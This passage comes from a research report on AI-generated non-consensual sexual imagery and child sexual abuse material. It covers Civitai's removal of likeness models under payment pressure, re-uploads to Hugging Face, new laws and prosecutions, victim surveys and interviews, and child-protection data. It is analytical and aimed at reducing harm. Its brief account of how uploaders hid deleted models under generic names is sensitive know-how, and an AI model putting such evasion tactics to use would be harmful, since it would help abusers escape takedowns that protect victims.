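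Civitai screened more actively for CSAM. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce it, and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models meant for photorealistic depictions of minors, and concluded that removal can work when a platform enforces its rules proactively. But they judged models by their names and descriptions, and Wagner and Cetinic found terms for sexualised minors in captions stored inside some model files.

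### How payment companies changed Civitai's policy

In spring 2025, payment companies pressed Civitai to restrict what it hosted. Civitai responded by banning depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. The bans applied whether or not a picture showed a real person. Civitai also stopped creators from earning money from content depicting real people and made such content harder to find.

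This did not satisfy the company that processed Civitai's card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May, after which users could not buy the site's virtual currency or start new memberships. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site was removing every model and image based on a real person, including harmless portraits. The ban also covered fan art of characters associated with a particular actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Civitai said it had to finish the removal that week to continue talks with new payment partners.

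The announcement also cited the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. Neither required such a broad ban. The US law deals with intimate images that someone has published or threatened to publish, and the EU law's provisions on deepfakes at the time mainly required companies to label them, so an add-on for ordinary portraits did not violate either law. The new laws may have made payment companies more cautious, but the deadline came from the payment talks.

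### What came down and what reappeared

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, according to records that Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 at the end of 2024. Creators were then adding almost 2,400 a month, and at that rate they would have added about 12,000 more by late May. The rest of the difference may come from models that nobody had tagged "celebrity".

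Some users had started saving copies when Civitai first reported pressure from its payment company. Their chat group had more than 100 members by the end of May. Civitai made many of the models inaccessible sooner than they expected, and one member told the group that thousands could not be backed up. Maiberg also quotes a prolific maker of NCII who said the removal had really affected them, but he doubted the ban would slow such people for long, since the original creators could upload their files elsewhere.

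By July the group had hundreds of members, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number removed. The uploaders had given them generic names so that searching for a celebrity wouldn't find them. But the researchers' list of deleted models included each file's hash, a fingerprint that stays the same when the file is renamed. Hugging Face could have used such a list to find exact copies automatically, though not altered versions.

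Removal from Hugging Face was slow. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's article. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025, the company had removed some of them but had not banned the most prolific uploaders. Transformer had also found a model intended for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. It had been on the site for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban. Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it. Neither outlet gives a date by which the remaining models were gone.

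The contrast with Civitai probably reflects how the two companies earn money. Civitai depended on users' card payments. Hugging Face is a general repository with large technology companies among its investors, so card processors have less power over it. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another specialised site, to which many of Civitai's users had moved, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies.

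### Measuring the net effect

A net effect is the difference between what happened across all platforms and what would have happened without the ban. If $Y_p$ is the number of likeness models on platform $p$ at some later date, and $\hat{Y}_p$ is the number expected there without the ban, then

$$\text{net effect}=\sum_p\left(Y_p-\hat{Y}_p\right)$$

Suppose Civitai had 50,000 likeness models before the ban and none two months later, when it would have had 57,000 without the ban. Suppose also that the ban led people to add 5,000 models to one site and 10,000 to another. The ban's net effect across the three sites would be 15,000 − 57,000 = −42,000 models. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 15,000 − 50,000 = −35,000, because it ignores the growth that the ban prevented.

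Measuring the ban's effect would require several months of records from each platform before May 2025, with the same definition of a likeness model throughout. Researchers would have to use hashes to avoid counting copies of the same file twice. They could estimate how many likeness models to expect without the ban from add-ons it didn't cover, such as those for landscapes, although the loss of card payments may have discouraged the creators of those add-ons too. A simpler check would be to test each month how many models on the list of 50,000 deleted ones are still publicly downloadable.

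People could keep using the model files they already had, so fewer models would not necessarily mean fewer images. To estimate abuse, researchers would need records from hosted generators, repeated surveys of victims, and counts from the sites where people post NCII. The counts by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro can't separate the effect of Civitai's ban from the effects of other events in spring 2025, and public posts don't show private use. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make images in private as the legal consequences of sharing them grow.

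### Civitai's rules and sites in 2026

Civitai responded to the payment problem by separating mature content from the rest of its site. According to Civitai, it launched a filtered view without mature content in August 2025 and turned this into a standalone service that accepted card payments in October. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* dates a full split to April 2026, when the main site became safe for work and mature material moved to a sister site.

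The two sites still share files. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's weekly updates, describes a feature from November 2026 that gives a model a different title, description and cover on each site but keeps the same files, reviews and download count. Civitai checks the safe-for-work page for mature content, so this control again applies to how a creator presents a model. The file itself may be able to produce mature content that the page doesn't show.

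Civitai revised its terms for the mature site in September 2026 and for both sites in October. The September changes narrowed some rules about sexual content but kept the ban on non-consent. In October, the company banned depictions of violence against minors on both sites and stated that the main site's ban on sexual content involving minors covers every style, including drawings. None of these changes lifted the ban on models of real people. When Civitai announced that ban in 2025, it said it was working with partners on ways to verify consent, which might allow some likeness models to return.

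Civitai made two smaller changes in October 2026 that affect enforcement. It now refuses a model file if another creator has already published it on the site. It could use similar matching to block re-uploads of deleted likeness models, though protecting creators is the only purpose given in the release notes. Civitai also stopped checking the captions submitted to its training service and now checks only the trigger word. Trigger words often give little indication of what an add-on produces, so moderators have less information than before.

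Developers' licences can also change what a platform offers. Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025, with no exception for invented or consenting adults. Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its online generator on 30 July, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), but copies on private computers kept working.

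### Whom the law binds

Most of the new laws apply to images and the people who make or share them, rather than to models. The table covers sexual images of adults. Laws on CSAM are stricter, and in the United States and the United Kingdom they also cover making and possessing it.

| | US federal law | EU law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who creates an image | Not covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Left mainly to national law | Commits an offence, as does someone who requests the image |
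| Person who shares it | Commits an offence | Member states must make this an offence by June 2027 | Commits an offence |
| Site that hosts it | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Must operate a system for reporting and removing illegal content | Has duties to limit illegal content |
| Maker of the tool | Not covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Falls under the ban on nudification apps | Faces a planned ban |

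The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, or to threaten to do so. It covers AI-generated images if a reasonable person could not tell them from authentic ones, so it does not cover an obvious drawing. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended harm, and the offence excludes matters of public concern. Platforms' duty to remove images took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. That month, Fanvue promised in its *New Policy* (2026) to remove images within 48 hours and take reasonable steps to find similar copies and prevent re-uploads.

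Neither a general model nor an add-on is itself an intimate image, so a victim can't use this procedure to have a likeness model removed. She could ask a platform to remove an explicit sample picture from the model's page, but the model file could stay. Civitai's old rule had the same gap. The Act also doesn't cover downloading a model or using it privately.

The EU has gone further on tools by banning nudification apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated CSAM. EU legislators added the ban to the AI Act, under which a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

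The ban therefore clearly covers an online demo that undresses people, even if its maker publishes it under an open licence. Whether it covers a general-purpose editor that will also undress people may depend on what the provider did to prevent this. An add-on alone is a less certain case because it does nothing until someone loads it into other software. The AI Act's duties for users don't apply to individuals whose activity is purely personal, so national criminal law still governs private use of a downloaded model.

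England and Wales have the law that reaches furthest into private use. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share intimate deepfakes without consent, but critics objected that people could still make them legally. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Since those offences took effect in February 2026, someone who makes NCII on a home computer can commit a crime without showing it to anyone. People who post requests for it on forums can also commit a crime, and Medeiros and colleagues identify such requests as a gap in US law. The 2025 Act does not make it an offence to possess a general model or a likeness add-on. In July 2026, the British government was planning to ban nudification apps by the end of the year.

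### Prosecutions, lawsuits and seized websites

US authorities have used the TAKE IT DOWN Act against both people who publish deepfakes and the sites they use. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice arrested two men in May 2026 for publishing thousands of deepfakes of women, some of whom were not public figures. In another case, a man sent deepfakes to at least six women, one of which also went to a victim's co-workers. In June, federal authorities seized two domains hosting hundreds of thousands of pornographic deepfakes, including some of legislators and heads of state, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey.

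State and city authorities have relied on other laws. On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney announced that his office had seized 12 domains under a court order. According to its statement, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026), people under investigation used AI tools to turn photographs and videos of about 1,200 people into realistic sexual material, which they sold through the sites. Most of the victims were women in public roles, such as actors, politicians and athletes. The office calls this the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake sites.

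*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites, says many more* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with a single complaint from a woman who had found images of herself. The seizures rest on a state law against disseminating or publishing such images, and prosecutors had charged nobody when the seizures were announced. Seizing a domain takes away a site's address, but its operators may still have the files and can register another name. The District Attorney's Office says it will monitor the sites for this reason. The office's statement doesn't identify the tools the creators used, so the case doesn't show how much of the material came from open-weight models.

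Authorities can also pursue toolmakers without a law aimed specifically at them. *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025) reports that one company agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites. Because the company settled, the case doesn't establish how a court would treat a general image model or someone who publishes an add-on.

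Other officials have tried to apply payment pressure more systematically. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general urged payment platforms and search engines to do more against deepfake NCII, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Treg Taylor Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025). Payment companies can act faster than courts and across borders, but they can do little about tools that people share for free.

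### Reactions to the Hugging Face findings

An AI Forensics report in July 2026 found almost no safeguards in Hugging Face's image demos. Within two days of its publication, Senator Maggie Hassan, the most senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to the company's chief executive. Her letter of 30 July asked how Hugging Face reviewed demos before they became public, how many it had removed for making NCII, and how a victim could report a tool. It requested answers by 20 August but did not compel the company to provide them.

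According to the letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools used, and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried. Even if platform-wide filtering is impossible, the company could test the most popular demos individually, as AI Forensics did with an automated program.

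The summary of *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) overstates the findings by referring to the majority of Hugging Face's models. The researchers tested only nine, all behind popular image-editing demos, and most of the site's models have nothing to do with pictures of people. The findings therefore support checks on image-editing demos much more than restrictions on open model repositories in general.

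### Lawful expression and rules based on consent

Several of these measures restrict far more than abuse. Civitai's ban covers respectful portraits, fan art and satire. The deleted models that 404 Media found included two of Vladimir Putin, which people could use to mock him. The site's earlier bans on fetish content applied to invented adults, who cannot be wronged. 404 Media describes payment companies as the "ultimate arbiter" of what is easily available online. These companies can exclude lawful material without a court deciding whether the restriction is justified, and the artists affected usually have no contract with them that would give them grounds to complain.

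Legal deadlines can have a similar effect. While the TAKE IT DOWN Act was before Congress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that 48 hours would be too short for platforms to examine many complaints, so they would remove lawful content to be safe. Victims have a strong case for the short deadline, since an image can spread widely in two days. But the Act doesn't require platforms to restore images removed after a false complaint.

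Restrictions on tools also affect researchers, who need to run and alter models to find their weaknesses. A ban on every model that can produce nudity would cover most capable open-weight image models and the work to make them safer. Exemptions can reduce this problem. The AI Act, for example, excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

Rules based on consent can be narrower than bans on explicit content. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms require uploaders to state whether the person depicted has agreed, and to provide evidence before the model goes online. Such a rule would not restrict models of invented adults or fictional characters, and it would allow people to publish models of themselves. Platforms would also not have to judge which kinds of lawful sexual content are acceptable.

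Consent is hard to verify, however. An uploader could forge a statement, or an abusive partner could pressure someone into signing one. A person might agree to portraits but not to sexual images, or later withdraw permission for a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Moderators would also have trouble recognising private individuals, and Maiberg points out that automated systems can't detect a likeness model of someone who isn't well known.

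Requiring consent for every likeness model would also block some political satire that a ban on explicit images would allow. Putin, for example, is unlikely to approve a model made to ridicule him. Requiring consent only for sexual depictions would protect satire, but Civitai had a similar rule before 2025, and it failed because people can download a harmless-looking model and use it to make sexual images.

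A service that generates images on its own computers can judge each request, so it can allow a cartoon of a president on a horse and refuse to make a nude image of the same man. A platform that offers models for download has to decide whether to host each one before it knows how people will use it. Requiring proof of consent before publishing a model of a private individual would restrict little lawful expression, because private individuals are seldom subjects of political satire. For public figures, a platform must either host some models that people will misuse or remove some that people would use only for satire and portraits.

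## Surveys, interviews and case reports on harm

Evidence on the harm from sexual images made without consent comes from surveys of the public, interviews with victims and creators, and counts of the material and cases that reach police and child-protection organisations. Few of these sources identify the software used to make an image, so most describe harm from AI-generated or altered images in general, and only some of that harm involves open-weight models.

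### Surveys of adults

In the studies reviewed in *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), between 1.8% and 14.1% of adults reported being victims of sexual deepfakes. The highest figure appears to come from a survey of 6,109 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, described in the same team's earlier paper, *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025). Just over 14% of those surveyed said someone had created, distributed or threatened to distribute a digitally altered image that showed them nude or in a sexualised way. About 8% said they had done this to someone else, and men and younger people were more likely to say so.

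*Behind the Deepfake* (2024) dates that survey to 2019, three years before the public release of Stable Diffusion, so the results can't reflect the effect of open-weight image generators. A "digitally altered" image could also be one edited by hand, and a person could answer yes because of a threat, whether or not any image existed. The 14% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many adults appear in AI-generated images today, though it indicates that sexual image manipulation was already common before these tools arrived.

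*Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a scoping review, found little research on prevalence and noted that many studies combine deepfakes with other abuse, such as the sharing of real intimate photographs. A combined rate can't show how common either kind is.

### Surveys of teenagers

Surveys of young people are more recent and include more direct questions about AI. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,003 people aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025 and asked only those aged 13 or over about deepfakes. It defined deepfake nudes as realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person that someone had made with technology. According to Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 4% of the teenagers said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had made such an image of them, while 7% had seen one of another minor and 13% weren't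 sure whether they had seen one.

An earlier survey, Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), included young adults and also asked whether respondents knew a victim. The table compares both surveys with a third American survey, Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Had an image made of them | Knew a victim | Made an image of someone else |
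|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Steel, January 2025 | 557 people aged 13–17 | 36.3% | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Thorn, late 2025 | People aged 13–17 | 4% | No comparable figure | 2% |

The share of people who know a victim can be far higher than the share who are victims. If one pupil in a class of 30 is a victim and everyone hears about it, 3% of the class are victims and the other 97% know one. Rumour can raise these figures further. In another Thorn survey, in 2023, 11% of minors thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, while only 2% in the later surveys admitted making one.

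The fall from 6% to 4% isn't good evidence that the abuse became less common. The 2024 survey included 724 teenagers, of whom 6% said someone had made an image of them, and Thorn's other percentages imply that the 2025 survey had about 600. If both were simple random samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{724}+\frac{0.04\times0.96}{600}}\approx0.023$$

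or 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference of 2 points is within that margin. Both rates may also be too low, because some victims don't know that an image exists and others may not want to disclose it.

### Why one survey found 36%

Steel's rate is six to nine times Thorn's, and the way Steel's survey recruited participants may explain much of the gap. A survey company showed 9,098 parents the consent form and a copy of the questions, and only 967 (about 11%) agreed. Steel acknowledges that their children may differ from the rest. For example, parents may have been more willing to agree if the subject had already come up at home.

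Suppose that 36.3% is right for the families who agreed, and that Thorn's 6% applies to the families who didn't. The overall rate would be about

$$0.106\times36.3\%+0.894\times6\%\approx9.2\%$$

This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the rate among the families who declined. Thorn also needed caregivers' consent for the minors in its 2024 survey, so its samples may have a similar bias of unknown size.

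Of the 936 people who started Steel's survey, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, although the company had approached parents it believed had a child of the right age. Steel excluded these people, but with so many unexpected ages, some of the remaining answers may also have come from the wrong person, such as a parent.

Steel also found that 55.3% of participants had used a nudification tool. This is compatible with Thorn's 2%, because Steel's figure includes people who made images of themselves, while Thorn asked only about images of someone else. Steel's figure is still surprisingly high, and it isn't reliable as a national estimate until a survey with better recruitment finds something similar.

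### Children in other countries, and who is at risk

The broadest international figure comes from a study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* reports that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The total must be a projection from a sample, since no survey interviews that many children.

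UNICEF adds that the rate was 1 in 25 in some of the countries. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) applies this rate to the whole study, which overstates the result. UNICEF's 1 in 25 (4%) isn't equivalent to Thorn's 4%, because UNICEF's rate covers one year and Thorn's covers a teenager's life so far.

In some surveys, boys and men report being victims more often than girls and women, even though likeness models and online requests heavily target women. In Thorn's late 2025 survey, 5% of teenage boys and 2% of teenage girls said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Men also reported more victimisation than women in the 2019 survey. Among the young adults in Thorn's 2024 survey, however, the rate was 10% for women and 6% for men.

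These groups are small, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The surveys also cover fakes that public image collections mostly miss, including those made as jokes among friends and those criminals use for blackmail. Teenage boys are frequent targets of sexual extortion. A widely circulated image is probably more likely to show a woman, even if boys are as likely as girls to have had some kind of fake made of them.

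Many people who haven't been victims fear that they will be. UNICEF reports that up to two-thirds of children in some countries worried about AI being used to create fake sexual images of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a British survey of 1,403 adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target. It suggests that deepfakes may affect the wellbeing of women who haven't been targeted, but says the subject needs more research.

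### What victims describe

Interviews give a better idea of what the harm involves. In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been victims of sexual deepfakes and 10 who had created, shared or threatened to create or share them. Eleven of the victims were women. A recruitment company found the participants, and the interviews lasted 48 minutes on average.

Victims described anxiety, depression, shame and a loss of self-worth. One woman drank heavily and came to feel partly responsible for what a man had done to her. A threat alone could have lasting effects, because the victim didn't know whether or when the perpetrator would carry it out. Studies of image-based abuse that includes the sharing of real photographs have linked it to post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. However, the 15 interviews can't establish how often deepfakes lead to either.

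The harm extended to work and family life. Someone had put fake images of one woman on a subscription page in her name, and her manager, who followed the page, told her he had thought it was a side job. Another woman worried about what a prospective employer's background check might find. A third worked with children in a small community and feared that someone might report her to her workplace. Her mother had also received messages about the images.

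Some victims withdrew from social life. One gave up social media and group chats and found it stressful to be in a room with people who might have seen the images. Another became suspicious when a partner wanted a photograph of her. Some also feared for their physical safety, and one woman received threats of violence against herself and her mother. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes a wider chilling effect, in which victims leave online spaces to avoid harassment.

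Flynn and colleagues identify having to prove that an image is fake as a burden distinctive to victims of deepfakes. A woman whose real photograph has leaked may be blamed for taking it, but she doesn't have to explain that the body isn't hers. In one case, the man who made the images insisted to the victim that they were really of her and said nobody else would know the difference. Several victims did not know how to convince an employer or a police officer that the images were fake.

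*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that participants' main fear was how quickly a fake could spread and be taken as credible evidence. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 84% of young people thought deepfake nudes harmed the person shown. When those people explained why in their own words, a quarter mentioned that viewers would believe the image was real. Of the 102 people who saw no harm, 28% said this was because the image was fake.

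The interviews are strong evidence that these harms occur, but not of how common each one is. People with severe or memorable experiences may have been more willing to take part. Flynn and colleagues also compared their interviews with published research on real intimate images, rather than interviewing both groups the same way. Some of the apparent differences may therefore depend more on how widely an image spread, or on who made it, than on whether it was fake.

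### Removal and redress

Victims often want assurance that an image is gone, but nobody can give it to them. One woman told Flynn and colleagues that she would have valued this assurance more than any other support. Australia's online safety regulator can order a platform to remove a deepfake, but it can't find every copy saved on private phones. Another woman said she was hurt as much by not knowing where an image might be as by the image itself.

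In Thorn's 2024 survey, 82 young people who said someone had made a deepfake nude of them described how they responded. The other respondents said what they thought they would do if it happened to them.

| Response | People who hadn't been victims: would do | Victims: did |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 62% | 34% |
| Report it to the platform | 57% | 35% |
| Block the person | 56% | 48% |
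| Go to the police | 53% | 21% |
| Report it to the school | 42% | 23% |
| Ignore it | 11% | 23% |

With 82 victims, each percentage in the last column could be off by about 10 points by chance. The gaps for telling a parent and going to the police are much larger than that. Many victims may have experienced something milder than the others imagined, so the gaps don't necessarily mean that people became too afraid to tell anyone. Still, a platform or police force that counts only complaints would miss most of the victims in this sample.

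The response victims expect can also discourage them from reporting. Flynn and colleagues interviewed one woman who dreaded having to explain the images to a male police officer. They also cite a study by Eaton and others of how people in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom judge such cases. Participants thought male victims had suffered less harm than female ones, and Black women less than Asian or white women. If officials share these assumptions, they may take some complaints less seriously.

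### Why people make these images

The creators Flynn and colleagues interviewed often described what they had done as casual. One man had searched online, clicked on a service from a list and uploaded a picture. Others said they were experimenting, having fun with friends or acting on impulse. One admitted that he and his friends hadn't thought about the woman's side because they assumed she would never find out.

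The researchers call this gradual, unplanned involvement "digital drift". They also draw on an older theory from criminology about how people excuse behaviour that they know others would condemn. Someone may deny that anyone was hurt ("It was only a joke"), blame the victim or claim to have had no choice. Another theory, male peer support, describes how men in groups encourage one another to see the abuse of women as normal.

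Thorn found 24 young people who admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Their reasons included sexual curiosity, a dare and revenge for bullying. Most had made images of adults, and about a third had made images of minors. Among them, 71% had learned about the tools through social media and 53% through a search engine.

These accounts differ from those of the forum users in earlier chapters, some of whom spent months improving their methods, sought status or sold commissions. The same measure may not work on both groups. A warning in search results might stop someone acting on impulse but is unlikely to deter a person who already runs a model at home.

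The samples are small and include only people who were willing to talk. Creators with more serious motives, such as controlling a former partner, have more reason to stay silent or to present their behaviour as a joke. Victims' accounts help to check what creators say. The man who insisted that fake images were real was using them to manipulate someone he knew, which is hard to reconcile with harmless experimentation.

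### What child-protection bodies count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that searches for CSAM, assesses reports from the public and works to have the material removed. Its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM in 2025, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Girls appeared in 97% of the images for which the analysts recorded the child's sex.

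Videos accounted for 3,443 of the items, up from 13 in 2024. The charity reports this as a 26,385% increase, which is correct but so large in large part because the 2024 figure was very low. The rise reflects a real technical change, since convincing AI video was rare in 2024 and common by the end of 2025. It doesn't mean that the total amount of AI-generated CSAM grew by the same proportion.

The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most serious category under UK sentencing guidelines, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they assessed. The charity concludes that people are using AI to make more extreme material. That may be right, but neither group is a random sample, so the difference could partly reflect where the analysts found the videos.

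The count includes only material that the charity's staff found or received, and they can't reach most of what is in encrypted chats or on private computers. They record an item as AI-generated only when its source or the data attached to the file indicates this, so they may count the most convincing fakes as photographs. The 8,029 items are also not a count of children, because many images may show the same child or a child who doesn't exist. AI-generated material remains a small share of all the CSAM the charity deals with.

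American figures have also risen sharply, from 4,700 cases in 2023 to more than 67,000 in 2024, according to Global Issues. These cases appear to be reports involving generative AI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for CSAM reports. The number of reports is not a count of confirmed victims, offenders or even distinct images.

Most reports to NCMEC come from technology companies. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM that they know about, but it doesn't require them to look for it. The number of AI-related reports, $R$, therefore depends on company practice as well as on the amount of material:

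$$R=N\times d\times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of AI-generated items on companies' systems, $d$ is the share the companies detect, and $a$ is the share of detected items they label as AI-related. If $N$ stays at 50,000 while detection rises from 10% to 40% and correct labelling from 20% to 60%, reports rise from 1,000 to 12,000. A single large company can cause such a rise by starting to scan its files. To measure a trend, NCMEC would need to count separately the reports from companies whose methods stayed the same.

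### Harm when no real child appears in the image

AI-generated CSAM involves a real child in many cases, though some of it shows a child who doesn't exist, and some people argue that this material has no victim. People have made likeness models of abuse survivors and used them to create new images. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined one forum that offered 202 models, some of which reproduced identified victims. A survivor may be an adult by the time the new images are made, and they can revive her fear that strangers will recognise her.

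That fear was widespread before generative AI. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had happened.

Wholly invented images can also harm children indirectly by taking up investigators' time. Police who find a realistic image have to work out whether it shows a real child in danger. They may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist, or wrongly dismiss a photograph of real abuse as synthetic. Defendants can also claim that genuine evidence was made by AI. The Internet Watch Foundation says such arguments are still limited in CSAM cases but expects them to become a greater problem.

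The effect on viewers is harder to establish. The charity cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact after viewing it. The respondents chose to answer a survey about their own offending, and the results can't show what they would have done without the material. The survey also concerns CSAM in general rather than AI-generated images.

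There is also no evidence for the suggestion that AI-generated CSAM prevents abuse by acting as a safe substitute, since nobody has shown that viewers go on to offend less. The case for treating this material as harmful doesn't depend on settling that question, because the harm to survivors and to investigations is better documented.

### School and police cases

Individual cases show how the abuse happens, but not how common it is. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudification apps. Investigators identified 11 boys who had made the images or passed them on through WhatsApp and Telegram. The boys needed only ordinary photographs of girls they knew, so avoiding intimate pictures would not have protected the girls.

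South Korea had a far larger crisis in 2024, when Telegram networks circulated thousands of deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In response, the government made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes.

These two cases suggest that many offenders are the victims' classmates. Cases like these may be easier to discover than abuse by a lone adult, since images that circulate in a school soon reach someone who recognises the people in them.

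In Operation Cumberland, which Europol supported in February 2025, authorities in 19 countries identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people over the distribution of fully AI-generated CSAM. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material made the investigation exceptionally difficult. The number of suspects is some evidence of how many people wanted the material, but little evidence of how many had the skill to make it.

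### Which tools caused the harm

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* distinguishes the model that creates an image from the interface people use to access it. This matters for attribution because an undressing app may run an open-weight model, a private one or a closed model from another company. Its customers often don't know which, so neither victims nor most creators could answer a survey question about the type of model used.

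| Evidence | What it reveals about the tool |
|---|---|
| Creators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed | Some used simple apps and websites, whose underlying models are unknown |
| Young creators in the Thorn survey | Some named AI apps and others named general photo editors |
| School case in Spain | Nudification apps, whose underlying models are unknown |
| Deepfake networks in South Korea | No tool identified in the IWF's account |
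| Sexualised images on X in December 2025 | Grok, a closed system |
| Forums that the Internet Watch Foundation monitors | Mostly models that people run on their own computers |

The evidence linking open-weight models to harm is strongest for CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for people who make it, based on analysts' observations rather than a count of images by tool. Members of some forums warn each other against hosted services such as Grok because the operator could identify them. People who use hosted services have less reason to appear on these forums, and the analysts have also found AI-generated CSAM on commercial chatbot sites.

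For images of adults and classmates, the evidence points more towards services that require no skill. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse*, a machine-written summary of research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026. That figure measures traffic, so it doesn't show how many users made an image.

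The missing information makes it hard to estimate how often open-weight models are involved. Suppose police examine 100 cases and find that 15 offenders used a downloaded model, 40 used an undressing service and 10 used a closed system such as Grok. In the other 35, the tool is unknown. The share of offenders who downloaded a model could then be anywhere from 15% to 50%. If all the undressing services ran open-weight models, up to 90% of the cases could have involved such models. Someone who wants to regulate downloads would need the first estimate, while someone who wants to regulate model developers would need the second.

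Knowing which tool was used in every case still wouldn't show how much harm open-weight models add. Without these models, some offenders would have used another tool, as the people in the 2019 survey must have done, and others would have given up or made something less convincing. Investigators could narrow the range of estimates by recording the tool whenever a seized device or a confession reveals it, and by asking the operators of undressing services which models they run.

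### Explicit images of no real person

The surveys and interviews above concern identifiable people, so they provide almost no evidence about explicit images of invented adults, which make up much of the lawful material on sharing platforms. Critics say such images encourage men to see women as objects, spread unrealistic ideas about bodies and make sexual violence seem normal. Wagner and Cetinic make a version of this argument about Civitai.

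Their figures describe what people post, not how it affects viewers. None of the studies described here has the design needed to measure an effect on attitudes. Researchers would have to follow comparable people who see different amounts of this material, or assign people to see it at random. They would also have to separate its effect from that of ordinary pornography, which many of the same people watch.

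A stronger objection is that people whose pictures were used in training may not have consented to that use or been paid for it. An adult performer, for example, may have agreed to appear in a film but not to help build a model that generates new sexual images. The objection applies even if nobody can recognise her in the results. This harm differs from the fear and loss of reputation that victims of NCII describe, and the surveys don't measure it.

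Making lawful images might also lead some people towards abuse, since both use the same skills. A few of the creators Mink and colleagues interviewed had made NCII, but the interviews don't establish whether making images of invented people led them to it. A study that followed newcomers from their first images could test this. It would need to include people who never target a real person, because records of known offenders can't show how many people make only lawful images.
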